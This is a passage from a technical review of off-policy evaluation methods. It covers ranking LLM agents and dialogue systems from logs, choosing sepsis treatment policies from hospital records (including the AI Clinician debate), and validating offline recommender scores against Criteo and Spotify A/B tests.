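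The software that converts an agent's text into actions also makes an action's exact probability impractical to compute, because many different texts can lead to the same action and their probabilities must all be summed. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote "go to garbagecan 1." in a simulated house. That command was not available, so the software executed the nearest match it found, "go to cabinet 1".

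Defining actions more coarsely can keep the weights manageable. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn as a separate choice of tool and style, and makes no claim about long-term value.

### Ranking dialogue systems from each other's logs

ENIGMA, an early success, doesn't need these probabilities. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 24 programs that sold flight tickets. Twenty people each held five conversations with every program and scored the results. To evaluate one program, ENIGMA used only the conversations with the other 23.

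ENIGMA belongs to the DICE family of methods, which learn a weight for each logged state and action. The underlying method assumes a process that never ends, but conversations end and vary in length, so ENIGMA pads them with dummy turns and joins the end of each to the start of another. It encodes the text with a pretrained language model, which helps it give similar weights to similar conversations. Finally, it divides by the sum of the weights, as weighted importance sampling (IS) does.

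The average Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.94, and 0.87 among the better programs alone. For a learned simulator of the customer, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.39. A method that fits only a Q-function gave estimates that stayed at zero for two programs the researchers examined closely. The researchers attribute such failures to the reward coming only at the end of the conversation.

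ENIGMA also did well on 29 chit-chat programs, with an average correlation of 0.92 over ten kinds of human rating. The average fell to 0.52 when the researchers kept only a tenth of the log, and also when they removed conversations with programs similar to the one under evaluation. The high correlations therefore depended on having plenty of data from similar programs. For the flight-booking programs, collecting such data meant testing each one in a hundred conversations, which is enough to rank them directly. ENIGMA would be more useful for evaluating a new program similar to the 24 already tested.

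*Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (2023) later applied a related idea to prompts, the instructions given to a model along with a question. It used logged answers to train a reward model, which predicted fairly accurately whether an unfamiliar prompt would produce a correct answer to a new question. Accuracy on single answers is only indirect evidence of how well the reward model ranks prompts, because it could still overrate some prompts relative to others.

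### How ADWM simulates an agent's surroundings

Liu, Xiong and colleagues instead learn a simulator, the Autoregressive Diffusion World Model (ADWM). STITCH-OPE, the diffusion method for robots, generates several states and actions together. That doesn't work for a language-model agent, which must read each observation before it can write its next action. ADWM therefore generates one observation at a time:

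1. Encode each logged observation, such as a web page, as a list of 64 numbers.
2. Train a diffusion model to generate the next list from the history and the latest action. It refines all 64 numbers together, so there is no early wrong word to distort the rest of the page.
3. Train small networks to predict the reward and whether the episode has ended.
4. For each agent to be evaluated, fit an adapter that turns a list into eight artificial tokens, which the agent reads in place of the page.
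5. Start from a logged first observation and let the agent and the diffusion model take turns until the episode ends.
6. Add up the predicted rewards in each simulated episode, and average the totals over many episodes.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has a different last step. It takes the highest cosine score in each episode and lists a "success bank" as an input, which suggests that the program measured how closely the simulation resembled a logged success.

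While generating an observation, ADWM adjusts it to fit the latest action and to make the agent's later actions more likely. The second adjustment is hard to justify in theory, because a real web page depends on what the agent has done, not on what it would do next. A perfect simulator would not need this adjustment.

According to Liu, Xiong and colleagues, the formula behind this adjustment recovers the candidate's true distribution of episodes if the model of the log is perfect. However, their derivation drops the behaviour policy's probabilities from an integral. Suppose the behaviour policy chose action L 90 per cent of the time and the candidate chooses L or R with equal probability. The formula multiplies the two policies' probabilities, so it gives L 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. The adjustment may still help an imperfect simulator by keeping it close to situations found in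 the log. Without the adjustment, the correlation on one task fell from 0.90 to 0.30.

### Results on four tasks

The tests used HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several articles), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments), ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and WebShop (a mock shopping site). Each log held 256 to 744 episodes, and the behaviour policies succeeded in 3.5 to 12.5 per cent of them. None of the logs contained episodes from the agent under evaluation, although two included episodes from earlier or later versions of it.

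In five of the six configurations, the candidates were versions of one agent that took a random permitted action at each step with probability 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and otherwise followed the agent's own policy. In the sixth, the candidates came from two HotpotQA agents, each at all five levels of randomness. On ALFWorld, with half the actions random, the natural logarithm of an episode's weight ranged from about −35 to 35, so the largest weight was about 10³⁰ times the smallest.

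The table gives Spearman correlations with measured performance. The last column, calculated from the published true values, gives the correlation when policies are ranked only by how rarely they act at random.

| Configuration | Policies | ADWM | Weighted IS | FQE | Plain IS | Least random first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 5 | 0.82 | 0.97 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
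| ALFWorld, first training round | 5 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, third training round | 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.70 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA, two agents | 10 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.52 | unknown |
| Mean of all six | | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.10 | −0.61 | |

ADWM is the only tested estimator with a positive correlation in every configuration, but with five policies, each correlation is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the first ALFWorld agent runs from −0.91 to 1.00, and only two of the five small configurations have a p-value below 0.05. The reported correlations use ADWM scores averaged over five random seeds. When calculated from one seed at a time, the correlation for the third-round ALFWorld agent ranged from −0.50 to 1.00.

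The true values are noisy too. On ScienceWorld, they correspond to 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 successes in 64 episodes.

The other methods' results are weak evidence of how well those methods could perform. ENIGMA uses the candidate policy's response to each logged history, but the fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) in this comparison used the highest-valued action instead, so it depended on the policy only through the amount of randomness. Liu, Xiong and colleagues consider the high correlations for weighted IS spurious and attribute them to ties between numbers too small for the computer to distinguish.

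Plain IS may have ranked policies backwards because random actions raise the probability of logged actions that the agent would hardly ever take. For example, if the agent gives a logged action a probability of one in a million and 20 actions are permitted, making half the choices random raises that probability to about 0.025. Policies with more randomness then get larger weights and higher scores.

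### Whether detecting randomness would be enough

Ranking the policies from least to most random does at least as well as ADWM in all five single-agent configurations, with an average correlation of 0.95 against 0.82 for ADWM. On HotpotQA and WebShop, the two methods give the same order. ADWM always scores the agent with no added randomness highest, and that agent was the best in four of the five configurations. On WebShop, the version with 25 per cent random actions did slightly better, at 0.085 against 0.073, but with 128 episodes each that difference could easily be chance.

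Liu, Xiong and colleagues recognised this weakness of the test when it favoured FQE. In the usual implementation, FQE's score falls automatically as the random share rises, so the score had a correlation of about 0.9 in every configuration. They called this an artefact and trained a separate Q-function for each level of randomness, and the average correlation dropped to 0.10.

ADWM's scores don't fall automatically in this way. They fall only if its simulated episodes turn out worse when the actions are random, so the results are some evidence that the simulator responds to an agent's actions. The same results are much weaker evidence that ADWM can correctly rank two competent agents, which is what a developer needs.

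ADWM's score can also change very little when an agent's true performance drops sharply. For the third-round ALFWorld agent, the true success rate fell from 25 per cent to zero as the actions became fully random, while ADWM's score fell only from 0.792 to 0.778. The scores of two well-trained agents could easily be even closer together.

The ten-policy comparison has a narrower interval, from 0.23 to 1.00, and includes two separately trained agents. But only five of its 45 pairs of policies compare the two agents at the same level of randomness. If the true order depended first on randomness and then on the agent, a score that did not distinguish the agents would still reach a correlation of 0.98. The paper does not report the second agent's true values or separate results for those five pairs, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether ADWM can distinguish the agents. Liu,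 Xiong and colleagues explain that they relied on random mixing because few developers release several versions of an agent that differ in performance.

ADWM also has settings to choose. On WebShop, encoding observations as 32 numbers instead of 64 changed the correlation from 0.90 to −1.00. The training losses, measured on held-out data, showed no consistent relation to the accuracy of the value estimates, so they would be a poor guide for choosing settings.

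### Scoring fresh responses to logged prompts

A developer can cheaply run every candidate language model on stored prompts without involving users, an option that hospitals and bus companies lack. This shows what each candidate would write, but not how good each response is.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared this approach with reweighting a log. It used 4,961 single-turn prompts and five policies: a Llama model that produced the log, a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, a larger model, and one instructed to be unhelpful. The "true" value was the average score from GPT-5. A cheaper model, the judge, also scored every response, and a sample of GPT-5 scores was used to correct the judge's scores.

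Weighted importance sampling put 38 per cent of the policy pairs in the right order, and a version with smoothed weights put 47 per cent in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Scoring fresh responses with the judge gave the right order for 94 per cent of pairs with the correction and 91 per cent without it. Identifying only the unhelpful policy and guessing the order of the rest would give 70 per cent, so the judge's scores must also have distinguished some of the other policies.

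One problem with reweighting was that the recomputed text probabilities were unreliable. The copy of the logging model should have had equal weights for all responses, but its weights were so uneven that the log's effective sample size was only about a quarter of its actual size. The log also contained too few of the responses typical of the candidate policies. Landesberg and Narayan defined "typical" for each candidate so that it included 90 per cent of the candidate's own responses. For the three policies that differed from the logging model, only 19 to 49 per cent of logged responses were typical by this definition. Smoothing made the weights much more even but could not add the missing responses.

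The 94 per cent measures agreement with GPT-5, not with users. GPT-5 and the judge both come from OpenAI and may share preferences that users don't have.

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, checked a similar approach against users' behaviour. At Meta, they compared training checkpoints and system prompts for a conversational assistant with the version already running. Each candidate answered 4,832 prompts from real conversations. A classifier trained on logs estimated whether the user would return within six hours. A formula then combined the classifier's score with three other facts known before launch to predict the effect on engagement.

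The formula was finalized before eight live experiments, which gave 113 comparisons. The live effect was statistically significant in 68 of them. The formula made 75 definite predictions, of which 58 were correct and none had the wrong direction. The classifier's score alone made 72 definite predictions, of which 24 were correct and 31 had the wrong direction.

As in the ADWM tests, a simple label, here the capability tier, explains much of the success. In 35 comparisons, the two versions came from different tiers, and the classifier's score had the wrong direction in 31 of them. The formula corrected this because it includes the difference in tier. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, the formula's F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real effects found, was 67 per cent, against 63 per cent for the classifier alone. That gain could be due to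 chance, and Li, Nath and colleagues note that choosing checkpoints and prompts mostly involves comparisons within a tier.

They also tested whether the formula could pick out the best few versions in each experiment. It identified 19 of 21 top places across 14 experiments, some of which they had used to develop it, and all seven top places in the four later experiments.

A response to a stored prompt covers only one turn, since the user's next message would depend on that response. Li, Nath and colleagues therefore continued each conversation with a simulated user. In six experiments, three simulated turns raised F1 from 68 to 82 per cent, but eight turns raised it only to 76. In a broader set of 11 experiments, three turns added 6.6 points, with an uncertainty range from −6.7 to 23.7.

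## Evidence from medical records and simulated patients

Hospitals have more reason than most operators to choose a policy offline, because a bad policy can kill patients and a live comparison needs many patients even when both policies are safe. A randomised trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20 to 18 per cent. Most of the studies below use the same hospital log, which contains fewer than 20,000 suitable patients.

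Researchers can't tell from medical records whether the chosen policy was the best candidate, because nobody ran the candidates and the true values needed to calculate regret are unknown. They can still check whether a score changes with some arbitrary choice, and whether two scores rank the same policies differently. If the rankings differ, at least one is wrong, but researchers can't tell which from the records. Measuring regret requires simulated patients.

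### A simulator with known answers

Tang and Wiens used a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Each simulated patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes. At each step, the policy chooses whether to give antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), so there are eight possible actions. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death. They trained 96 candidate policies with fitted Q-iteration, varying the network, the learning rate and the number of training rounds, and scored them on 10,000 separate episodes. Because they knew the simulator's probabilities, they could calculate every policy's true value exactly.

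The table gives the rank correlation, averaged over ten repetitions, and the number of extra models an analyst has to train to score all 96 candidates.

| Score | Rank correlation | Extra models |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) | 0.89 | 1,920 |
| Weighted importance sampling (IS) | 0.74 | 1 |
| Learned simulator | 0.66 | 2 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 | 1,921 |
| Critic's value, or temporal-difference error | under 0.3 | 0 |

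FQE and weighted IS also had the lowest regret@1. The doubly robust score, which combines the two, ranked policies worse than either, and its regret@1 sometimes exceeded 0.5, equivalent to about 25 extra deaths per hundred patients. With a shortlist of five, all the methods except those in the last row had almost no regret.

FQE takes a lot of computation because it fits a new network in each of 20 rounds for every candidate. Weighted IS needs only one model, which estimates the behaviour policy's probabilities. Tang and Wiens therefore used weighted IS to pick 24 candidates and FQE to rank them, which cut the number of FQE networks to 480. Regret was as low as with FQE alone, or slightly lower. The two-step procedure did worse than FQE alone when the validation log had only 500 episodes, probably because weighted IS was then too noisy to choose a good shortlist.

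Weighted importance sampling worked best when the candidate policies took an action other than their preferred one 10 per cent of the time, and fitted Q evaluation was more reliable with at least ten rounds. The usual rules of thumb gave results close to the best. This is reassuring because a hospital would have no true values to tune against.

The simulator was an easy test in other ways. A third of the candidates had only one or two rounds of training, too few to learn much about a reward that comes at the end of an episode. Weighted IS clearly separated policies with positive values from those with negative ones, which accounts for some of its correlation. More importantly, the behaviour policy in the main experiment chose treatments at random, so every treatment was well covered and none was more likely to go to sicker patients. Regret rose somewhat when the log came from a nearly optimal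 policy. Real doctors don't choose treatments at random, and they know things about their patients that the records omit.

### How the AI Clinician was chosen

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used real records to choose one treatment policy from 500. The policy decides how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give in each four-hour period. They chose it as follows:

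1. Take the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and group the patients' measurements into 750 states. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
2. Pick 80 per cent of the patients at random and count how often each action led from one state to another. Ignore transitions seen fewer than five times.
3. Calculate the policy that does best in the resulting model, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death.
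4. Score that policy by weighted IS on the other 20 per cent of patients, and resample those patients to find a 95 per cent lower bound.
5. Repeat for 500 models and keep the policy with the highest lower bound.

Komorowski and colleagues then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions from a second database. Its median score was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. If we ignore discounting, these scores correspond to death rates of about 8 and 22 per cent. They concluded that the value of the policy's treatment was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations.

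Such a large fall in deaths would be extraordinary, since according to the same paper, all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed. Using a second database protects against the winner's curse, but not against a bias in the scoring method, which would affect both databases.

The comparison also depended on how the researchers grouped the patients' measurements. When they kept the policy fixed but estimated the doctors' behaviour from 500 different groupings, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound 66 per cent of the time.

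### Which patients determine the score

Shortly before the AI Clinician appeared, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of its developers, tested a similar policy on records from the same hospital in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Their test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatment the policy recommended throughout, and only those patients had any weight in the score. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

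When weights vary without being zero, analysts usually calculate the **effective sample size** as

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

If one patient in a hundred has as much weight as the other 99 together, the effective sample size is about 4. Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by letting their policy depart from its recommendation 1 per cent of the time. This probably helped very little, because that 1 per cent is split among 24 other actions. A patient whose treatment differed from the recommendation once therefore counts about 2,400 times less than a similar patient whose treatment always matched it.

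Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling favours policies that avoid difficult cases. Patients who die despite good care lower the doctors' score but have little effect on the score of a policy that would have treated them differently.

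Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the zero-drug policy's score is meaningless because it comes only from patients healthy enough to need neither treatment. They said their own policy does not benefit in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They added that when a policy and the doctors disagree, the data provide little evidence about who was right.

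The reply explains the zero-drug result and shows that the AI Clinician did not get its high score simply by withholding drugs. But the explanation is also an admission that weighted IS can rank a dangerous policy above current practice. A policy that gives more vasopressor overall could still get its score mainly from patients with short, uncomplicated stays. The effective sample size and the condition of the most heavily weighted patients would be better evidence of whether this happened than the average dose.

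Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model estimated a death rate of 22.47 per cent under the doctors' treatment, almost exactly the actual rate of 22.5 per cent. This is a useful check on the model, but it tests the behaviour policy, not the policy the researchers proposed.

Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the learned policy's recommendations is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses for their learned policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. All three plots had the same U shape, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero, and the three vasopressor plots were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the survivors' treatment.

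One remedy is to consider only policies that stay close to what doctors do. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022) describes policies that make recommendations only where doctors seem to have several reasonable options. These policies had effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice and a few hundred or fewer for earlier attempts on the same data. But such a policy can't improve on current practice where it makes no recommendation.

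### Confounding

A large effective sample size does not help if doctors acted on information that the records omit. A **confounder** is anything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, such as how ill a patient looks. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, but the records do not show which ones. A drug lowers the death rate from 50 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 8 per cent in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90 per cent of severe cases and 10 per cent of mild ones.

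| Policy | Death rate in the log | True death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the drug | 37% | 24% |
| Never give the drug | 14% | 30% |

The better policy looks much worse in the log because most of the patients who received the drug were severely ill. Adding more patients would not correct this error. Weighted IS and FQE would both reproduce it because, for a single decision, both amount to comparing the average outcomes of the two groups, so agreement between them is not evidence that confounding is absent.

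As Gottesman and colleagues explain, no statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder, so researchers have to rely on medical knowledge. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a 2024 study of a sedative, is a careful example. It reports FQE, weighted IS and effective sample size together, and its model of the doctors' decisions includes age, sex, body mass index, ventilation and shock, among other factors. The model adjusts for these factors but not for anything the hospital did not record.

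Researchers can deliberately create confounding in a simulator. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a version of the sepsis simulator in which the behaviour policy depends on whether a patient has diabetes, then hides the diabetes status of a quarter of the patients. A ranking test on such logs would be closer to hospital conditions than one on logs of randomly chosen treatments.

Analysts can also introduce confounding by simplifying the records too much. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 states and learned a treatment policy, then repeated the grouping from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 states, they agreed on 14 per cent. If two patients in the same state differ in ways that affected their treatment, the analyst has discarded a confounder that the hospital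 recorded.

### When two scores disagree

Gottesman and colleagues compared their learned policy with the doctors' policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. The weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy. Weighted per-decision importance sampling showed no clear advantage for the learned policy and ranked the no-treatment policy highest.

Neither result is convincing. The no-treatment policy did well because its score came from the healthiest patients, as in the AI Clinician study. The doubly robust score relied on a learned model that was far too optimistic. With the discounting used and stays of average length, a policy that saved every patient would have a value of about 51, but the model's estimates reached about 70.

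Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies that choose treatment every one, two, four or eight hours. Their data covered 18,377 intensive-care stays, 5.9 per cent of which ended in death. They scored survival as 100 and death as 0. On the validation data, weighted importance sampling gave scores close to 100 to policies with small effective sample sizes, and the scores fell as the effective sample size rose.

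Chance alone could produce much of this pattern. If ten patients are drawn at random from this log, there is a 54 per cent chance that none of them died. A policy whose score effectively rests on ten patients could therefore easily score 100 without being any better than the doctors. The top scorer among many candidates would tend to be such a policy. Sun and Tang therefore chose the highest scorer among policies that met a minimum effective sample size, but they set the minimum by hand and acknowledge that this could bias the results.

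They also scored the selected policies with FQE. The table shows the eight policies they tested on data divided into one-hour steps. "Neighbour" and "network" refer to the method that estimated the doctors' behaviour during training, which determined the actions a policy could choose.

| Policy | Weighted IS | Effective sample size | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, 4 hours | 97.58 (1st) | 26 | 94.11 (6th) |
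| Network, 8 hours | 96.35 (2nd) | 16 | 96.19 (4th) |
| Neighbour, 2 hours | 96.26 (3rd) | 47 | 96.87 (1st) |
| Neighbour, 1 hour | 95.82 (4th) | 48 | 94.38 (5th) |
| Network, 1 hour | 95.69 (5th) | 160 | 96.38 (3rd) |
| Network, 2 hours | 93.83 (6th) | 68 | 92.22 (8th) |
| Neighbour, 8 hours | 93.33 (7th) | 50 | 93.38 (7th) |
| Network, 4 hours | 90.62 (8th) | 30 | 96.43 (2nd) |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of only 0.07, and the policy that FQE ranks second comes last by weighted IS. Most of the disagreement comes from the three policies with effective sample sizes below 40. Without them, the correlation is 0.8 and both methods rank the same policy first. Random orders of five policies would agree at least that well about 7 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that requiring a minimum effective sample size makes the rankings more consistent.

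The uncertainty intervals don't show which score to trust. The weighted IS intervals overlap heavily. The FQE intervals are only about 0.2 wide, and for four of the eight policies they don't contain the estimate itself. They come from resampling the patients, so they are unlikely to reflect errors in the fitted Q-function.

Some researchers now give the scores less prominence because of these problems. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, a 2022 sepsis study, puts them in its supplement, explaining that an obviously bad policy can score very highly.

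### What the reward measures

Even a perfect estimate of true value can lead to the wrong choice if the reward is wrong. The AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival. Jeter and colleagues objected that doctors give fluids and vasopressors to correct low blood pressure within minutes or hours, and that the policy could not learn this from a reward that does not include blood pressure. They built their own version of the policy from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

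Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a single patient, and that the recommendations came from a different model trained on a different group. They also defended using survival as the reward, because trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and treatments that improved short-term measurements had sometimes reduced long-term survival. This is a strong argument for survival as the goal, but a reward that comes only at the end makes evaluation harder. Weighted IS can then evaluate a policy using only the patients whose whole course of treatment resembled its recommendations.

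The definition of success can greatly affect how policies compare. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) tests policies that decide when simulated cancer patients should take breaks from a drug. The learned policy kept the disease from progressing for an average of 50.4 months, against 29.6 months for AT50, an existing rule for scheduling breaks. The researchers then counted progression only if the tumour grew during treatment. Under that definition, the learned policy achieved 53.8 months and AT50 52.6, and withholding the drug whenever permitted did as well as the learned policy. This measure ignores growth during breaks, so it can't show whether a policy schedules them well.

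Other parts of the set-up can also change the conclusions. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the results for simulated policies depended on when they could intervene and how far they adapted to each patient, and that more effective policies were not always safer. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a reward learned from comparisons between patients' courses of treatment instead of one fixed by hand.

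### Dividing a small data set

Treatment logs are often small, and good outcomes under unusual treatment may be rare. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) shows that the result can then depend heavily on which patients the analyst uses for training and which for selection. With the same algorithm and settings, different splits of 1,000 episodes from a sepsis simulator produced policies whose true values and scores both varied widely.

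Suppose a log of 200 episodes contains four that show how to earn a high reward. If the analyst splits the log at random into training and validation halves, all four end up in the same half about 12 per cent of the time. In that case, either no candidate can learn the good behaviour, or the analyst can't tell from the validation data that it is good. With the common split of 80 per cent for training and 20 for validation, the validation set contains none of the four about 41 per cent of the time.

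Nie and colleagues propose a procedure called split, select, retrain:

1. Divide the log at random into two equal parts.
2. Train a policy on one part with each combination of algorithm and settings, and score it on the other part by weighted IS or FQE.
3. Repeat with several new random divisions.
4. Average the scores for each combination and choose the highest.
5. Train a final policy on the whole log with the chosen combination.

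In the 200-episode example, the chance that each of five random divisions puts all four episodes on one side is about one in 40,000. Nie and colleagues prove that in some tasks a single division has a substantial chance of choosing a much worse policy, while averaging over enough divisions almost certainly identifies the best combination. They tested the procedure on eight data sets from healthcare, education and robotics, with up to 540 combinations for the sepsis simulator. They report that it produced better policies than the alternatives, sometimes by a substantial margin when the log was small.

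Splitting the data into random halves also has an advantage over leaving out one patient at a time, which is common in other small-data problems. With only one episode in the validation set, weighted IS multiplies its reward by a weight and divides by the same weight, so every policy gets the same score: the reward observed under the patient's actual treatment.

The AI Clinician's developers also split their data many times, but they kept the policy with the best single result instead of averaging. Each policy was scored on its own random set of validation patients, so a high score could partly reflect an easy group. Averaging all 500 results would have shown how well the training method usually did, although it would not have identified one policy to deploy.

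Repeated splitting reduces the effect of an unlucky split, but it can't correct for confounding or poor coverage, because every part comes from the same log. It also multiplies the computation. Trying 96 combinations on five splits requires 480 training runs before the final one, and FQE would then have to score all 480 policies. The final policy has no score of its own because it is trained on every patient's data, and holding some patients out to score it would leave fewer for training and selection.

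## Offline rankings compared with live outcomes

Online services try new policies on users every week, so they can check an offline ranking in a way that hospitals cannot. In an **A/B test**, a company randomly assigns users to the current policy or a new one and compares the results. Most published comparisons of offline scores with live outcomes come from such tests, with a few from classrooms and robot laboratories.

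### One decision at a time

Most online services treat each visit as a separate decision. The policy observes a context, such as the user's history and the time of day, and chooses what to show. The reward is usually a click, a purchase or a stream. This one-step case, called a **contextual bandit**, removes two of the main difficulties in off-policy evaluation. Contexts don't depend on earlier actions, so a candidate policy's choices can't lead to states missing from the log. The importance weight is also a single ratio, so it can't grow with the horizon. According to *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), importance sampling (IS) has worked in short tasks such as online educational games.

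Even a single decision can have millions of options. A service that shows six of 20 products in order has about 28 million possible lists, and its log will contain few of the lists that a candidate policy would choose. The one-step view also leaves out delayed effects. A policy that fills the page with tempting but disappointing items may earn more clicks per visit while driving users away.

### Thirty-nine tests of product recommendations

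Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, compared offline estimates with the results of 39 A/B tests at Criteo, an advertising company. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they used the log of users who saw the current policy to estimate how many more clicks the new policy would get. They then compared that estimate with the actual difference in clicks between the two groups of users.

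They left out plain IS because its intervals were so wide that it would never have shown either policy to be better, and capped the weights at 100 instead. Capping reduces the variance, but it removes reward from actions that the new policy chooses much more often than the current one does. Its designers hoped those changes would help, so a capped score tends to be too low for a good new policy. No cap kept both variance and bias acceptably low. In one test, the variance was acceptable only with a cap below about 100, while keeping the worst-case bias under 1 per cent required a cap above 10²³.

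The researchers therefore tried to estimate the reward that capping removes. In their example, a tenth of customers are registered and are worth 10 each under the current policy and 12 under the new one. The rest are worth 1 under both. The current policy is therefore worth 1.9 on average and the new one 2.1. If capping keeps only 70 per cent of the weight for registered customers and all of it for the others, the new policy's capped score is 1.74. Dividing by the total remaining weight raises it to 1.79, which is still below 1.9, so the company would reject a better policy. Dividing separately within each group of customers gives the correct 2.1.

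The table shows how four versions of the score compared with the live results. The false negative rate is the share of real improvements that the offline test misses. The margins are 10 to 90 per cent ranges.

| Score | Correlation with live difference | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capped IS | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 0.64 ± 0.11 |
| Capped IS, normalised over all users | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 0.33 ± 0.11 |
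| Capped IS, normalised within groups | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.28 ± 0.08 |
| Capped IS, normalised for each context | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.16 ± 0.09 |

Gilotte and colleagues consider false negatives much worse than false positives. The company loses a few weeks on an A/B test if a bad policy passes the offline test, but it never runs a good policy that fails, so it never learns of the mistake.

A correlation of 0.49 is useful but leaves most of the variation in live results unexplained. Each of the 39 tests used its own log to compare one new policy with the current one, so the correlation shows whether larger estimated gains went with larger real ones across tests. An analyst choosing a policy also needs to know how well the score would rank several candidates on a single log, which the correlation doesn't show.

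### Twelve playlist policies

*Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) ranked several candidates on one log. In the summer of 2018, Spotify ran 12 policies for recommending playlists, each on about 1 per cent of users. The live measure was how often a user who saw a playlist streamed a track from it for at least 30 seconds. The best policy's rate was 1.56 times the baseline's. With more than 40 million observations per policy, all but one of the 66 pairs of policies differed significantly, so the true order is unusually certain.

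The researchers then scored all 12 policies offline in four ways. Three used 1.34 million records from production systems that sometimes made random choices. The fourth used 6,285 sessions in which users saw playlists in a completely random order. The table's third column is calculated from the published rankings, excluding the baseline.

| Score | Kendall's correlation | Without the baseline | Live value of top scorer | Its live rank |
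|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS capped at 100 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.38 | 9th |
| IS capped at 1,000,000 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 1.38 | 9th |
| IS capped at 100,000, normalised | 0.64 | 0.56 | 1.49 | 2nd |
| Plain IS on random playlists | 0.39 | 0.27 | 1.42 | 6th |

The normalised score was clearly the best. It put 82 per cent of the pairs in the right order and ranked the two best policies in the top two places, though in the wrong order. The policy ranked first by the other capped scores was worth 1.38 times the baseline, which is also the average of all 12 policies, so an operator who relied on those scores would have done no better than by choosing at random.

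The score with a cap of 100 was the least accurate but had the narrowest intervals. Nearly every pair of policies appeared to differ significantly under it, because capping had removed most of the variance and the intervals did not measure the bias. The normalised score had much wider intervals. Its top scorer was statistically tied with six other policies, and these seven included the five that did best with users, so its intervals would have been a reasonable guide to which policies to test live.

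Gruson and colleagues knew the live results when they compared caps, so an operator without those results might not have found the best setting. However, the choice of cap mattered less than the normalisation. With normalisation, the second-best policy was the most likely to rank first at every cap of 1 or more. Without it, the truly best policy never had more than a 1 per cent chance of ranking first.

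Spotify's problem was also easier than Criteo's. Besides the user's own recent listening, Spotify had only about 200 playlists to recommend, and the researchers treated each playlist as a separate choice. They note that a playlist's value may depend on what appears next to it, which could explain some of the disagreement between the offline and live results.

### Advertising without logged probabilities

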